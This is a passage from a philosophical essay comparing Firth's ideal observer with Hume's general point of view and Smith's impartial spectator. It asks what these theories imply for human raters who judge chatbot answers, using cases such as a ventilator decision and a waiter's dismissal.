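4. If she lives them one after another and remembers them, her memories change the later ones. After ten years in a capital city, she can't find out what it is like to have known only one village.
5. If she forgets each life before the next and recovers all her memories at the end, she will have a collection of verdicts from inside different lives. These may conflict, and having the information does not determine which verdict should prevail.
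6. Full information therefore does not give us one authoritative ranking.

Critics have attacked several of these steps. Gwern reports that Anton Tupa, in a 2006 dissertation, denies the first. Tupa thinks a judge can assess a life without taking up the point of view of the person living it. He doubts that knowing what something is like matters to evaluating it, which is plausible for a career but much less so for chronic pain. Gwern himself objects that the argument assumes an infallible judge. Anyone who follows a moral theory, whichever it is, will sometimes face a question they can't answer, so an argument that rules out fallible judges would rule out every theory.

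This reply helps only on the evidential reading. If the informed judge's preference is what makes a life good for someone, the judge can't be wrong about it, so we can't excuse a conflict between her verdicts as an occasional mistake. A reader who commented on Gwern's post offers a better defence for the constitutive reading, which is that some lives may be incomparable, as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. A theory that gives no ranking in such cases would then be accurate. But the standard would have gaps, and we don't know how many of the hard cases fall into them.

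Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, focuses more on what so much information would do to the person who received it. Her examples include choices between a secular and a religious life, or between a life in business and one in the arts. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) reconstructs the argument using the example of someone who must choose between a life of sympathy for others and a life of stubborn obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, one must already be a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely between them that no character would be left to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that the adviser is impossible.

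Rosati also asks why the person should care what this adviser wants. In an example from Norlin's review, someone freely tells her friends about their faults. To know how this feels to them, her fully informed self must be able to feel for them. If she cannot do so herself, she may not care what her informed self wants, and Shemmer quotes Rosati's suggestion that she could say this person is "not really her". Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to a related charge, that the theory ties a person to her current motives and cannot address what kind of person to become. He counts her personal ideals among those motives. She then has a reason to listen to a kinder adviser if she would like to be kinder than she is, but not otherwise.

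Peter Railton tried to account for the differences between the informed self and the actual self by defining a person's good as what her informed self would want her actual, less informed self to want. An informed self who loves advanced mathematics need not want it for an actual self who never learned algebra. But Shemmer points out that the informed self then needs some standard for adjusting her desires to the actual self's situation. She might want leisure for herself and hard work for her actual self. We could rule this out by requiring her to be benevolent, but then we would be using the idea of the person's good to explain what her good is. The informed self's new desires may also go beyond the evidence. In one of Shemmer's examples, she goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and then wants her actual self to convert as well.

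Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, agrees with much of Sobel's case but bases his own more on human limitations. In Gwern's summary, Loeb argues that it would take lifetimes to learn enough, and that a person's judgments might keep changing as more information came in. Gwern answers that the laws of psychology are only one of many possibilities that physics allows, so a sufficiently powerful mind could do what ours can't. That may rescue a theory in which any informed mind will do, but Firth's observer has to be otherwise normal. A mind with unlimited memory and attention would be so unlike ours that we couldn't assume it had normal reactions. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, quotes Sobel's more general version of this difficulty, that the limitations the theory removes play a fundamental part in shaping our capacity to value things.

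The complaint that the adviser is "not really her" does not apply directly to Firth's account of morality, because he never claimed that his observer was an improved version of you or me. The problem of incompatible points of view is worse for him. Rosati's adviser has to appreciate every life one person might lead, while Firth's observer has to imagine vividly, and all at once, what everyone in the world experiences. To judge the nurse's lie, the observer must feel the father's comfort as the father felt it, which depended on believing the nurse's answer, while knowing that the answer was false. Firth could reply that imagining a deceived man's relief doesn't require being deceived. That seems right for a single scene but is harder to believe of whole lives.

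Together, Rosati's and Brandt's arguments also create a dilemma for Firth. An observer who keeps enough of a normal personality to prefer one outcome to another may disagree with observers who have different personalities. If omnipercipience leaves the observer with no settled personality, disagreement is less of a threat, but it is unclear why he would react at all.

### Asking only for the relevant facts

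An obvious remedy is to require the observer to know less. Kawall notes that Carson, in 1984, and Brandt asked only that the observer be fully informed about the case under judgment. A judge who needs to know only the father's history, the son's accident and the nurse's motives doesn't have to experience many different lives. Campbell (2018), in a dissertation on moral value, likewise asks for a spectator who is "properly informed". Murphy suggests that full-information theories of well-being might escape Sobel's and Rosati's objections if they required less information, and Norlin makes a similar point about knowing all that a person is capable of knowing.

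Firth considered giving the ideal observer only the relevant facts, but rejected this option. He held that a fact is irrelevant to the wrongness of an act if an ideal observer would react to the act in the same way whether or not he knew the fact. Using relevance to define the ideal observer would therefore be circular. Giving the observer all the facts avoids this problem, since nobody has to choose among them.

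Brandt later proposed a way to choose the relevant facts without moral judgment, by counting a fact as relevant if it would affect what the person wants. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, describes the procedure, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy and meant as a test of which desires are rational. The person draws on the science of her day, other facts for which there is publicly accessible evidence, and logic. She then repeatedly and vividly pictures every item of this information that would affect the desire being tested.

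This test is free of moral judgment, but it counts too much as relevant. Someone who pictures a surgeon's incision vividly enough may turn against an operation that she has good reason to want. If we applied the test to moral reactions, a patient's accent would count as relevant whenever it changed how people felt about him. The limit to current science would also make what is good for a person depend implausibly on the year in which she asked, an objection that Gwern attributes to Loeb. Velleman himself objects to the vividness requirement. Words, pictures and stories can represent the same fact but have different effects on what a person wants. "She is on a ventilator" and a photograph of her on the ventilator may report the same fact. If the photograph changes someone's mind, we still have to decide whether it informed her better or just upset her.

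Whoever asks for "all the relevant facts" therefore has to use some moral judgment in choosing them. This defeats a definition that is supposed to explain morality in wholly non-moral terms. It is a much less serious problem for someone who wants good evidence about a particular act, because she can defend her selection, hear objections and revise it, as a court does when it decides what evidence to admit. But the resulting judgment is still based on facts that someone chose partly on moral grounds, and that choice needs its own defence.

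### One rater's case

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her 81-year-old mother has been on a ventilator for twelve days after a stroke. The doctors recommend stopping treatment, but her brother objects. She asks whether it would be wrong to agree with the doctors. Answer A says it would not be wrong if her mother would have wanted treatment stopped. Answer B tells her to refuse because patients sometimes recover. A rater has to choose between them.

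| | What the rater knows | What someone could supply | What nobody could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical outlook | The mother's age, the stroke, the twelve days | Scans, the doctors' estimate, survival rates for similar patients | How this patient would have fared under the option the family rejects |
| The mother's wishes | Nothing | A written directive, her children's memories of what she said | What she would choose now if she could understand her condition |
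| The family | The brother objects | His reasons, any quarrel over money, who has been caring for her | How brother and sister will feel about the decision in ten years |
| What it is like | Whatever the rater has lived through herself | Accounts by former patients and by bereaved relatives | The experience of everyone involved, felt from the inside and compared |

By definition, Firth's observer knows everything in the last column. If stopping treatment is right only when such an observer would approve, neither the rater nor the doctors can be sure that it is right. But the rater only has to compare two pieces of advice, and the chatbot can base its advice only on what the woman wrote and on general knowledge. In Kawall's terms, the rater can ask which answer would leave the woman justified in what she did next, and she can judge that without knowing how the mother would have fared.

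The facts a developer should supply from the third column therefore depend on what the label is for. If the label is meant to grade the advice, the rater needs the survival rates. If recovery from such a stroke is very rare, answer B misleads the woman, and a rater who doesn't know the rates may mistake it for kindness. The rater should perhaps not see the mother's written directive, because the chatbot never saw it and the rater might mark down a sensible answer for not mentioning it. If the label is instead meant to record a moral verdict on stopping this patient's treatment, the directive may be the most important document in the file.

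Someone also has to decide what goes into the file. Another patient may be waiting for the bed. A doctor who thinks her duty is to the patient in front of her would leave this out, and an administrator who thinks a hospital should save as many people as it can would include it. The brother may stand to lose his home when his mother dies, which some people would treat as a reason to discount his objection and others as a reason to help him. Two developers could give the same raters different files, neither containing a false statement, and get opposite majorities, and both could truthfully describe the raters as informed.

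A developer can test whether leaving out a fact changed the labels by giving half the raters the file that mentions the waiting patient and the other half the file without it. This is Firth's test of relevance, with ordinary people in place of the ideal observer. If the labels match, including the fact probably did not matter for this case. If they differ, the fact influences raters, and she still has to decide whether it should influence them.

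## Hume's general point of view

David Hume, writing two centuries before Firth, tried to explain how people who know only part of a story and care more about their friends than about strangers still agree about who is honest or cruel. He thought they judge from what he called a general point of view. Any of them can take it up without becoming omniscient, whereas Firth's observer has none of our limitations.

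### Sympathy and the trouble it causes

In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume traces moral approval to sympathy, by which he means the way feelings pass from one person to another, rather than pity. We see a man's face or hear his voice, infer what he feels, and form an idea of the feeling so vivid that we begin to feel it too. We can also sympathize when we see the causes of a feeling. Hume says watching people lay out bandages and heat the irons for an operation would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had begun.

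According to Hume, we approve of someone's character when it benefits or pleases other people, or the person herself, because we share that pleasure through sympathy. A single act matters only as a sign of the person's character. Hume would therefore ask what the nurse's lie reveals about her. She could have said the same words to the dying man out of tenderness towards frightened people or out of a habit of avoiding awkward conversations.

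Hume raises two objections to his own theory that moral esteem comes from sympathy. The first is that we sympathize more with people near us than with people far away, yet we esteem the same good qualities equally in England and in China, so esteem seems to come from something else. The second is that sympathy depends on what actually happens to people, yet we admire a generous man even when he is in a dungeon and can help nobody. Hume writes that "virtue in rags is still virtue", even though there are no happy beneficiaries to sympathize with.

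### How we correct our first reactions

For Hume, moral judgment begins with setting aside our own position. If we each judged people from our own position, we would constantly contradict our neighbours, and would contradict ourselves whenever our circumstances changed. Hume compares setting it aside to the way we allow for distance when we look at something. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we don't say it has become less beautiful, because we know how it would look nearby.

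Hume's moral example is a diligent servant, who may inspire more affection in his employer than Marcus Brutus does. Brutus helped kill Julius Caesar, and Hume admires him as a patriot. The employer still doesn't call the servant the better man, because he knows he would admire Brutus far more if Brutus were equally close to him. He may never feel that admiration, but Hume says experience teaches us to correct our feelings, or at least our language when we can't change the feelings. So the daughter could judge the nurse fairly while remaining angry with her.

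Once we have left our own position, Hume suggests that we judge a person by sympathizing with her "narrow circle", the people who deal with her. The nurse's circle is mainly her patients, their relatives and her colleagues. Their pleasures and pains affect us less than our own do, but they are the same people whoever is judging, so Hume expects spectators who attend to them to agree.

Hume also has us judge a trait by its usual effects, even when luck changes the outcome. We admire a well-designed house even if we know nobody will live in it, and we admire the generous prisoner because generosity usually helps people. The daughter would have to ask how the nurse's way of comforting patients usually affects them. Her father's wish for the truth would count heavily against the nurse if she habitually ignored such wishes, but much less if she usually took care to learn them and failed once.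 Firth's observer, by contrast, would consider everything that followed from this particular lie.

Relying on usual effects can lead a spectator to miss exceptions. Chamberlain (2024), in *Hume's "General Rules"*, argues that Hume's general rules are quick, automatic beliefs, like the one we express by saying that birds lay eggs. That sentence is true even though male birds don't lay eggs. "Dying people want comfort" may be true in the same way, and a spectator who relies on it may overlook the patients who want something else.

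### A standard that ordinary people can reach

Firth and John Rawls read Hume as an early ideal observer theorist. Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's "General Point of View" Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, finds this reading tempting but wrong. An ideal observer would respond to a person's effects on everyone, while Hume's spectator considers only the usual effects on the person's narrow circle. Sayre-McCord considers these limits an advantage because the standard exists to help people who start from different positions settle their disagreements.

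Unselfish people have such disagreements too. In one of Sayre-McCord's examples, a parent objects to how another parent has treated his child, while the other parent was acting out of concern for her own. Both are moved by sympathy, so stronger sympathy of the same kind would make the quarrel worse. They need a standard that both can apply. Sayre-McCord compares such a standard to the one for colour, which is how things look to normal sight in daylight. We could have chosen a different colour standard, and might do so if we evolved to see ultraviolet light, but the present one works because nearly everyone can use it, whereas nobody can consult an ideal observer. Sayre-McCord grants that whether Hume's standard is the best available is open to debate.

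His argument explains well why people would adopt Hume's standard. It gives a weaker reason for stopping there, since people can also agree by ignoring the same victims. Sayre-McCord notes that Hume judges statesmen by their effects on the whole of their own country, but not on other countries. A minister who enriched his country by ruining its neighbour could then win approval from everyone who took up the general point of view. In *Stability and Justification, Another Look*, Louis Loeb reports the philosopher Erin Kelly's related worry that theories based on sympathy may endorse distorted judgments because we care more for people inside our group than for outsiders.

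Sayre-McCord says that those who want to count everyone's pleasures and pains must explain why we should care about people for whom we have no sympathy or other feeling. Hume's later work helps them do so. In the *Conclusion* of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume says that barbarous behaviour in any country or age repels him once he considers the harm it tends to do. If we can feel for an ancient tyrant's victims, we can also feel for the minister's victims across the border, so we already have the kind of reason Sayre-McCord asks for.

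### Whether the circle is a reliable guide

Sympathizing only with a person's narrow circle may also mislead us. In *Hume's General Point of View*, Ben-Moshe collects the main objections from Hume's commentators. Rachel Cohon and Annette Baier point out that people show different traits to different people. A nurse may be gentle with patients and contemptuous towards cleaners, and a spectator who sympathizes only with the patients won't learn of the contempt. Cohon adds that one trait can affect members of the same circle differently, as the nurse's lie affected father and daughter. Jacqueline Taylor notes that the members may be biased. If relatives dislike a nurse because she is foreign, a spectator who shares their displeasure also takes on their prejudice.

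Stephen Darwall's objection applies even if the people around the nurse are fair-minded and know everything about her, because our sympathy with them still depends on how close we are to them. The colleague will feel more for the ward staff, and the daughter more for bereaved families. If so, Hume has only moved the variation from our feelings about the nurse to our feelings about the people around her.

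Cohon concludes that Hume was explaining why people's moral judgments are as uniform as they are, not saying when those judgments are justified. An explanation of a general tendency can hold despite many exceptions. Ben-Moshe replies that Hume writes of a right and a wrong taste in morals, which is the language of justification. He also says that most moral theorists want to know whether our judgments are justified. That is true, but it isn't evidence of what Hume meant, so the reply rests mainly on Hume's wording. If Cohon is right, we can still use Hume to predict where raters will agree, but not to argue that the judgments they agree on are right.

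Chamberlain, in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the "Common Point of View"*, questions the assumption, shared by most of these commentators, that our moral feelings vary and need correcting. He argues that, by Hume's own account of usual effects, we respond to the type of trait, so the thought of a kind person in China produces as much moral approval as the thought of one in England. Only our affection, gratitude or anger varies. We then take up the common point of view by voicing only the calm moral feeling, without having to imagine ourselves in anyone's circle. Chamberlain proposes this for the second *Enquiry* and remains unsure about the *Treatise*, where Hume does write of correcting sentiments of blame. On his reading, the daughter needs to distinguish her disapproval from her anger rather than learn more about the nurse's other patients, and making that distinction may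 be harder.

### Ben-Moshe's two stages

Ben-Moshe takes his repair from Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. In it, the standard for art is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, delicate feeling, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote* about two men asked to judge a barrel of wine. Both like it, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. The others laugh at both men until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Each man had noticed something real that the other missed, which is a good reason to want a joint verdict.

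Ben-Moshe applies this structure to moral judgment. In the first stage, each spectator sympathizes with at least some of the people in at least some of the judged person's social circles. Almost anyone can do this, whereas Hume thought true critics of art were rare. In the second stage, the spectators reason together. They pool what they have learned about the person's effects on others and compare their reactions to find where nearness has biased them. They aim for full and unbiased knowledge of how her character affects everyone in all her circles. No single spectator is likely to reach it, but it is their standard for success.

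In the nurse's case, three people would talk to each other: one who has sympathized with her patients, one with their families, and one with the cleaners. Hume describes a similar conversation in the second *Enquiry*. Four acquaintances praise a man called Cleanthes, one for his fairness, another for his industry, a third for his wit, and a fourth for his calm in misfortune. Together they give a fuller portrait than any of them could have given alone. But their reports are consistent, and Hume doesn't show what they should do if one of them had found Cleanthes cruel.

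The second stage might not work as Ben-Moshe hopes, for two reasons. The first is that conversation spreads feeling as well as information. Hume counts party zeal among the effects of sympathy, and in the *Conclusion* he says that hardly anyone can stay cool while a crowd is inflamed. Ben-Moshe expects the first stage to make spectators calmer and so easier to correct by reasoning. This seems likely if they come from different circles, but if they have all listened to the same relatives, they may strengthen one another's feelings.

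The other is temperament. Hume observes in the *Treatise* that we tend to approve of characters like our own, so a mild man's idea of perfect virtue contains more benevolence and a bold man's contains more courage. They can differ in this way without being ignorant of anything or close to anyone involved, which counts against Ben-Moshe's view that fully informed and unbiased spectators would agree. Brandt made the same objection to Firth. Talking may not remove the difference, since the two men could know everything about the nurse's effects on other people and still disagree about whether her gentleness makes up for her lack of candour.

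### What a rating task would have to show

Suppose a restaurant manager asks a chatbot to write a message dismissing a waiter who has missed three shifts. Answer A is a curt dismissal. Answer B suggests asking the waiter for an explanation first and includes a draft. The rater usually sees only the request and the two answers, not the waiter, the colleagues who covered for him, or the family that depends on his wages.

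She can imagine them, but common instructions give her little reason to. In borderline cases, OpenAI tells raters to consider which output they would rather receive, which means sympathizing with the manager, who is only one of the people affected. Anthropic's early raters wrote the messages themselves, so they were already in the manager's position and had the most reason to prefer outputs that suited them.

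To let a rater take up Hume's point of view, the developer would have to describe the other people to her, and brief descriptions might not be enough. Hume compares two Roman historians who both convince us that Nero was cruel. Suetonius reports the facts coldly, while Tacitus describes the condemned men and their grieving friends, and only Tacitus makes us feel much. A note that reads "employee absent, three shifts" is like Suetonius's account. A page in the waiter's own words would be closer to Tacitus's, but it could also decide the rater's judgment if the manager got only one line. Hume notices this effect in our opinions of conquerors, whom we hate while we think of the provinces they devastated and admire again when we turn to the heroes themselves. So the developer should give each party roughly equal space and include people the rater is unlikely to side with.

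As in the ventilator case, the rater is grading advice, so she doesn't need to know why this particular waiter was absent. Hume's reliance on usual effects suits her task better than a complete file would, because developers use her label to train a model that will answer many managers. She should consider how each kind of answer usually affects managers and workers, so she needs to know the common reasons for missed shifts and what tends to happen to people who receive such messages. She would be judging a tendency to answer in a certain way, which is something like a trait, and Hume thinks traits are also what we judge in people.

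Ben-Moshe's second stage would require raters to talk. A developer could give some of them the manager's account and others the waiter's, record their choices, and then let them exchange accounts and reasons. Suppose 80% of the first group and 30% of the second prefer answer A before the exchange, and 55% and 50% prefer it afterwards. The exchange has cut the gap between the groups from 50 points to 5, removing most of the difference that came from which account each group read. The remaining division within each group might reflect temperament. The near-agreement between the groups could still be wrong if neither account mentioned the colleagues.

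### Whether moral words already contain the correction

Text authors seldom go through anything like these two stages, but Hume gives a reason to trust their moral words more than their feelings. In the *Conclusion* of the second *Enquiry*, he says that a man who calls another his enemy or rival describes his own situation, and nobody else has to share his hostility. If he calls the other man vicious or depraved, he expects his listeners to agree, so he has to appeal to something that would also move them, such as harm to society. Hume thinks language had to develop this way because people with different interests use the same words, and words of praise and blame could be useful to all of them only if based on shared interests.

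This suggests an argument for using text as training data. The daughter's anger depends on her position. If she writes for strangers that the nurse was cruel, they can answer that the nurse was trying to comfort her father, and she may withdraw the word and write instead that she cannot forgive the nurse. When many writers are open to such answers, their use of "cruel" should be closer than their anger is to what people in different positions can accept. A model that learned this use would learn from partly corrected judgments. A perfect record of what the same people felt would lack the correction, because people can correct what they say without changing what they feel, as the servant's employer shows.

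The argument is fairly convincing for writing that reaches a mixed audience able to object. It applies less well to private diaries, or to forum threads in which readers have only the narrator's account. Even at its best, it gives more reason to trust writers' general moral terms than their verdicts on particular acts. Hume points out in *Of the Standard of Taste* that "virtue" implies praise and "vice" implies blame, so anyone who writes that we should be charitable adds almost nothing to the meaning of "charitable". Homer and the French author Fénelon both praise prudence, but Homer's prudent Ulysses often lies, sometimes for no advantage, while Fénelon has Ulysses's son risk his life rather than depart from the truth. Training on both books would give a model consistent evidence that prudence is good but conflicting evidence about whether a prudent man lies. Nearly all writers praise kindness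 and condemn cruelty, but they can still disagree about which of the two the nurse showed. The most informative passages for a model describe an act in detail and then judge it, and these are also where Hume expects the apparent agreement to break down.

A writer may expect agreement from an audience much smaller than humankind. Someone writing for a party newspaper can call the other side depraved and be confident that every reader will agree. Even Hume's essay has an example of this. He complains that the Qur'an praises or blames actions only as they help or hurt believers, and he calls the book "wild and absurd", presumably expecting little protest from his European readers. He writes as if applying a standard for everyone, but he may have tested his words only on people who already agreed with him.

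A shared vocabulary also depends on who contributes to it. Nurses, doctors and bereaved relatives write about lies to the dying, and they can answer one another when someone uses "kind" or "cruel" unfairly. Patients who believed such a lie usually die without learning the truth, so they cannot object to what the others write.

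## Smith's impartial spectator and the condition of impartiality

A patient who dies believing a nurse's merciful lie resents nobody, so a spectator who only picks up other people's feelings will not resent the nurse on his behalf. Adam Smith's version of sympathy can include such a patient, because it doesn't depend on what he actually feels. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith explains sympathy as imagining ourselves in another person's situation, and what we feel there may differ from what that person feels. For example, we pity a man who has lost his reason even while he laughs and sings, and we pity the dead.

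Kauppinen (2013) gives a modern example in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*. You believe your partner spent last night innocently gambling with a friend. The friend knows he was cheating on you and feels angry on your behalf, while you are content. Kauppinen calls this truth-adjusted empathy, because the friend imagines your situation with true beliefs in place of your false ones. A spectator can do the same for the dying father and feel a resentment the father never felt.

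What a spectator feels may depend on whom she imagines being. Ben-Moshe points out that Smith first describes sympathy as imagining how we would feel in someone's place, and later as imagining how that person would feel there. A spectator who prefers comfort to truth might forgive a comforting lie until she imagines being someone who has always wanted the truth.

### Approval as a match between feelings

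Smith thinks we approve of a feeling when we imagine the situation that caused it and find that we share the feeling. If a friend's grief is far stronger than any we can feel for him, we think it excessive. If he laughs at a joke and we laugh as heartily, we think the joke deserved it. Hume's spectator approves of the nurse because he shares the pleasure she brings to others. Smith's spectator imagines standing at the bedside when the father asks about his son, and approves of the nurse's pity if the spectator would have felt as much.

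She then has to imagine being the daughter, and she may find she shares the daughter's anger too. Kauppinen describes a similar conflict between a beggar and a rich man who brushes past him. Anyone who sympathizes with the beggar resents the rich man. But the rich man says he has worked hard for his money and thinks charity discourages self-reliance, and anyone who sympathizes with him may resent the beggar. A third party could escape the discomfort by ignoring one of them, but this would make the quarrel worse. Kauppinen argues that she should instead adjust her sympathy until anyone who made the same effort could share the result. This means feeling less for people close to her and more for people who are distant or different.

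Smith also notices that we share some feelings more readily than others. Grief moves us a little before we know its cause, but a stranger's fury tends to turn us against him, because we can see whom he threatens but not what provoked him. For this reason, a rater who reads an angry complaint about a nurse may side with the nurse. Finding out what happened would correct this, but the rater often has no way to do so.

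### The wish to deserve praise

Smith says we learn to judge ourselves by being with other people. A person who grew up alone would no more think about the beauty of his own mind than that of his own face, because he would have no mirror. Other people's faces and behaviour serve as our mirror. We see them approve of some of our feelings and dislike others, and we begin to look at our conduct as they would.

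Other people's reactions are often a poor guide to our own conduct, however. Our neighbours may not know what we did, or may gain something by flattering us. Smith thinks we notice this because we want to deserve praise as well as receive it. Praise for something we didn't do gives us little satisfaction, just as a woman should take little pleasure in compliments on her complexion if she knows they are due to her make-up. We therefore imagine a spectator who knows the facts and has no connection with us, and ask what he would think. Smith describes this as dividing ourselves into two people, a judge and the person judged.

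Ben-Moshe suggests how a child might come to want to merit approval. A boy's mother mistakenly praises him for a drawing his brother made. He is pleased at first but later dissatisfied because of her mistake. Later still, he wants someone else to judge his own drawings, since his mother would praise anything he made. The story answers an objection from the philosopher Nick Zangwill, who says that people sometimes act well because it is right, without seeking anyone's approval. On Ben-Moshe's account, such people want to merit approval, and they can satisfy that wish even if nobody ever approves. He acknowledges that he offers no empirical studies showing that most people have this wish.

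The difference matters to a rater whose pay depends on her approval rating. If she wants only a high rating, she should pick the answer she expects other raters to pick. A rater who wants to deserve her rating will sometimes pick an answer that lowers it, because she thinks a well-informed stranger would prefer that answer.

### A spectator with human feelings

Like Firth's dispassionate observer, Smith's spectator sets aside emotions about particular people when he judges, but he is still a human being who feels grief, pity and resentment on behalf of others. Smith thinks such a spectator would be repelled by a man who grieved no more for his own father than for anybody else's. Smith prefers novelists and dramatists to the ancient Stoics as teachers of family affection, because the Stoics wanted us to regard our own losses as we regard a neighbour's. So an impartial spectator can approve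 of the daughter's partial grief and still ask whether her anger at the nurse is too strong.

Firth's observer resembles Smith's spectator in that he can feel compassion and might approve of children who grieve most for their own parents. The two theories differ more over human limitations. Smith said he was asking what "so weak and imperfect a creature as man" approves of, not what a perfect being would approve of. He allowed that luck affects his spectator's feelings to some degree. If the father had recovered, found out about his son and suffered terribly from having been deceived, Smith's spectator might condemn the nurse more severely, even though she had said the same words for the same reason.

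Ben-Moshe considers this humanity an advantage. He argues that we can recognize Smith's spectator as a better version of ourselves, whereas nobody could recognize themselves in Firth's. Smith's spectator needs only the facts the case requires, though Ben-Moshe concedes that some political decisions may require more than ordinary people can manage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith’s Moral and Political Philosophy*, Smith shows an unusually strong trust in the judgment of ordinary people throughout his work. If Smith was right to trust them, an ordinary rater could be an impartial spectator, provided we know what "impartial" requires of her.

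### Three things called impartiality

Impartiality can mean having no stake in a case, giving equal weight to everyone concerned, or being free of the prejudices of one's own society. Smith asks for all three, but a judge can have one without the others.

Smith tells us to weigh our interests against another person's with the eyes of a third person who has no stake, in the sense of having no particular connection with either. A colleague judging a nurse who is her friend fails this test. A stranger passes it simply by being a stranger, but she could still care far more about nurses than about patients.

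Giving other people's interests equal weight requires more than feeling for them. Smith imagines a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man says some sad and sensible things about it and then sleeps soundly, although he would lie awake if he were to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the thought of sacrificing all those people to save the finger. Smith attributes this to conscience, through which the man recognizes that he is "but one of the multitude" and judges the others to be his equals, even though he still feels more for himself.

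Smith wants us to give other people's interests the same weight as our own when our conduct affects them. He does not ask us to grieve constantly for distant people whom we can neither help nor hurt. Nor does he mean that we should add up gains and losses. He says a poor man must not steal from a rich one, even if the money would do the thief much more good than the loss would harm his victim.

A judge can do all this and still ignore some of the people affected. A slaveholder might settle a dispute between two other slaveholders fairly, with nothing to gain from either, and never consider the slaves they were quarrelling over.

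### From a society's spectator to a universal one

Smith accepts that some standards properly vary from place to place. Manners that people admire in Russia would seem rude at the French court, and a Polish nobleman's thrift would look like extravagance in Amsterdam. But he thinks custom can also corrupt judgment, more through particular practices, such as the killing of newborn children in ancient Greece, than through a nation's general manners. Still, he says in *Of the Influence of Custom and Fashion Upon Moral Sentiments* that no custom will ever reconcile us to the conduct of a Nero.

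Smith's book does not make clear whether each society has its own impartial spectator or there is only one. Ben-Moshe's modest ideal observer theory includes both kinds. A societal spectator knows the facts and has no stake, but applies the standards of his own society. A universal spectator also considers everyone an act affects, whether or not that society regards them as relevant. The universal spectator leaves room for local manners but rules out practices such as slavery and genocide.

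Ben-Moshe explains how a slaveholder could get from one to the other:

1. He learns more about the people he has enslaved and imagines himself in their situation.
2. His conscience begins to take their interests into account.
3. He becomes able to imagine being one of them, with their fears and attachments in place of his own.
4. He sees their interests and points of view as equal to his.

His example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton contradicts people who called Africans savages. He had often slept in African towns with a house full of trade goods and only a mat for a door, and had felt safer than he would have in London. He asks readers to imagine how men must have felt on board when they had never seen the sea and feared that their captors would eat them. He also tells of a crewman who threw a crying infant into the sea,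 and expects any mother who reads this to pity the Africans.

Newton's essay shows what the change can look like, but it is weaker evidence of what causes it. He had converted to Christianity in 1748, which Ben-Moshe grants may explain part of the change. But he then commanded slave ships for several years, so neither his faith nor his close acquaintance with Africans was enough to change his mind during that time. Newton also wrote from a captain's perspective. Ottobah Cugoano, who had published his own attack on the trade a year earlier, did not have to imagine being a slave, because slave traders had captured him as a boy.

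Smith condemned the slave trade in 1759, when it was legal and profitable in Britain. In a passage reprinted in the Independent Institute's *Adam Smith’s Condemnation of Slavery, 1759*, he calls the captives "nations of heroes" and their captors "the refuse of the jails of Europe". His example shows that people could reject this prejudice while living in a society that held it, but not how many would.

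Sagar (2025), in *Adam Smith, David Hume, and the Problem of Moral Relativism*, argues that neither philosopher answers the relativist. Hume had compared different moral customs to the Rhine and the Rhone, which rise in the same mountains and flow in opposite directions. Sagar imagines someone from the Rhine who learns that people on the Rhone drown infants. Hearing that the two peoples' customs have a common source doesn't tell her whether drowning infants is wrong. She also realizes she would approve of it if she had grown up there, which makes her conviction look like an accident of birth.

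Ben-Moshe would say that the people on both rivers already expect moral judges to be impartial. They disagree about who counts, and they can learn who does. This gives the woman from the Rhine more to say than Hume's comparison does. But a slaveholder can want fairness among slaveholders without being committed to fairness towards slaves. Ben-Moshe calls this limit arbitrary, and the slaveholder will deny that it is. If he defends it with false beliefs about Africans, someone like Newton can correct him. If he knows the facts and doesn't care, it takes a moral argument to show that he should. On the evidential reading, that argument can appeal to what slavery does to people, but on the constitutive reading it seems to need the authority of the universal spectator, which is the point in dispute. The same problem arises wherever someone sets the limit. Smith calls his spectator "a man in general",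 and someone who objects to the treatment of animals could ask why the limit should be humanity.

### Strangers with loyalties

Raters who judge a case between strangers usually have no stake in it, but they may still favour one group over another. Sap and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Annotators with Attitudes*, using two online studies with politically diverse participants. They asked people to rate how toxic social media posts were, and measured their political leanings and their agreement with racist statements. Conservative raters, and those who agreed more with the racist statements, were less likely than others to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic.

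None of these raters had a personal quarrel with the people who wrote the posts, so they would all have passed a test for conflicts of interest. The findings are correlations, so they do not prove that the beliefs caused the ratings. A difference between conservatives and liberals also doesn't show which group is prejudiced. The result for racist beliefs is easier to interpret, because a rater who thinks less of Black people is a poor judge of whether a post insults them.

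Arzberger and colleagues review studies that connect raters' experiences, social positions and beliefs to how they label toxic language, sentiment and political stance. They also cite studies in which people's ratings depend on more than fixed traits such as age or gender. If so, a developer can't remove group loyalties by recruiting equal numbers of men and women, or of old and young. According to Arzberger and colleagues, one recent project found that people's preferences vary much more than the outputs of language models do, and that raters often see options too similar to reveal this variation. Two raters with opposite loyalties may therefore give the same label because neither answer touches on what divides them.

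### Judging without knowing who you are

Some researchers have tried to make people more impartial by asking them to decide from behind a veil of ignorance, a device that the philosopher John Rawls proposed for choosing the basic principles of a society. People behind the veil choose without knowing which position in the society they will occupy. Smith's spectator has nothing to gain or lose, whereas a person behind the veil has a stake in the outcome but doesn't know which position will be hers.

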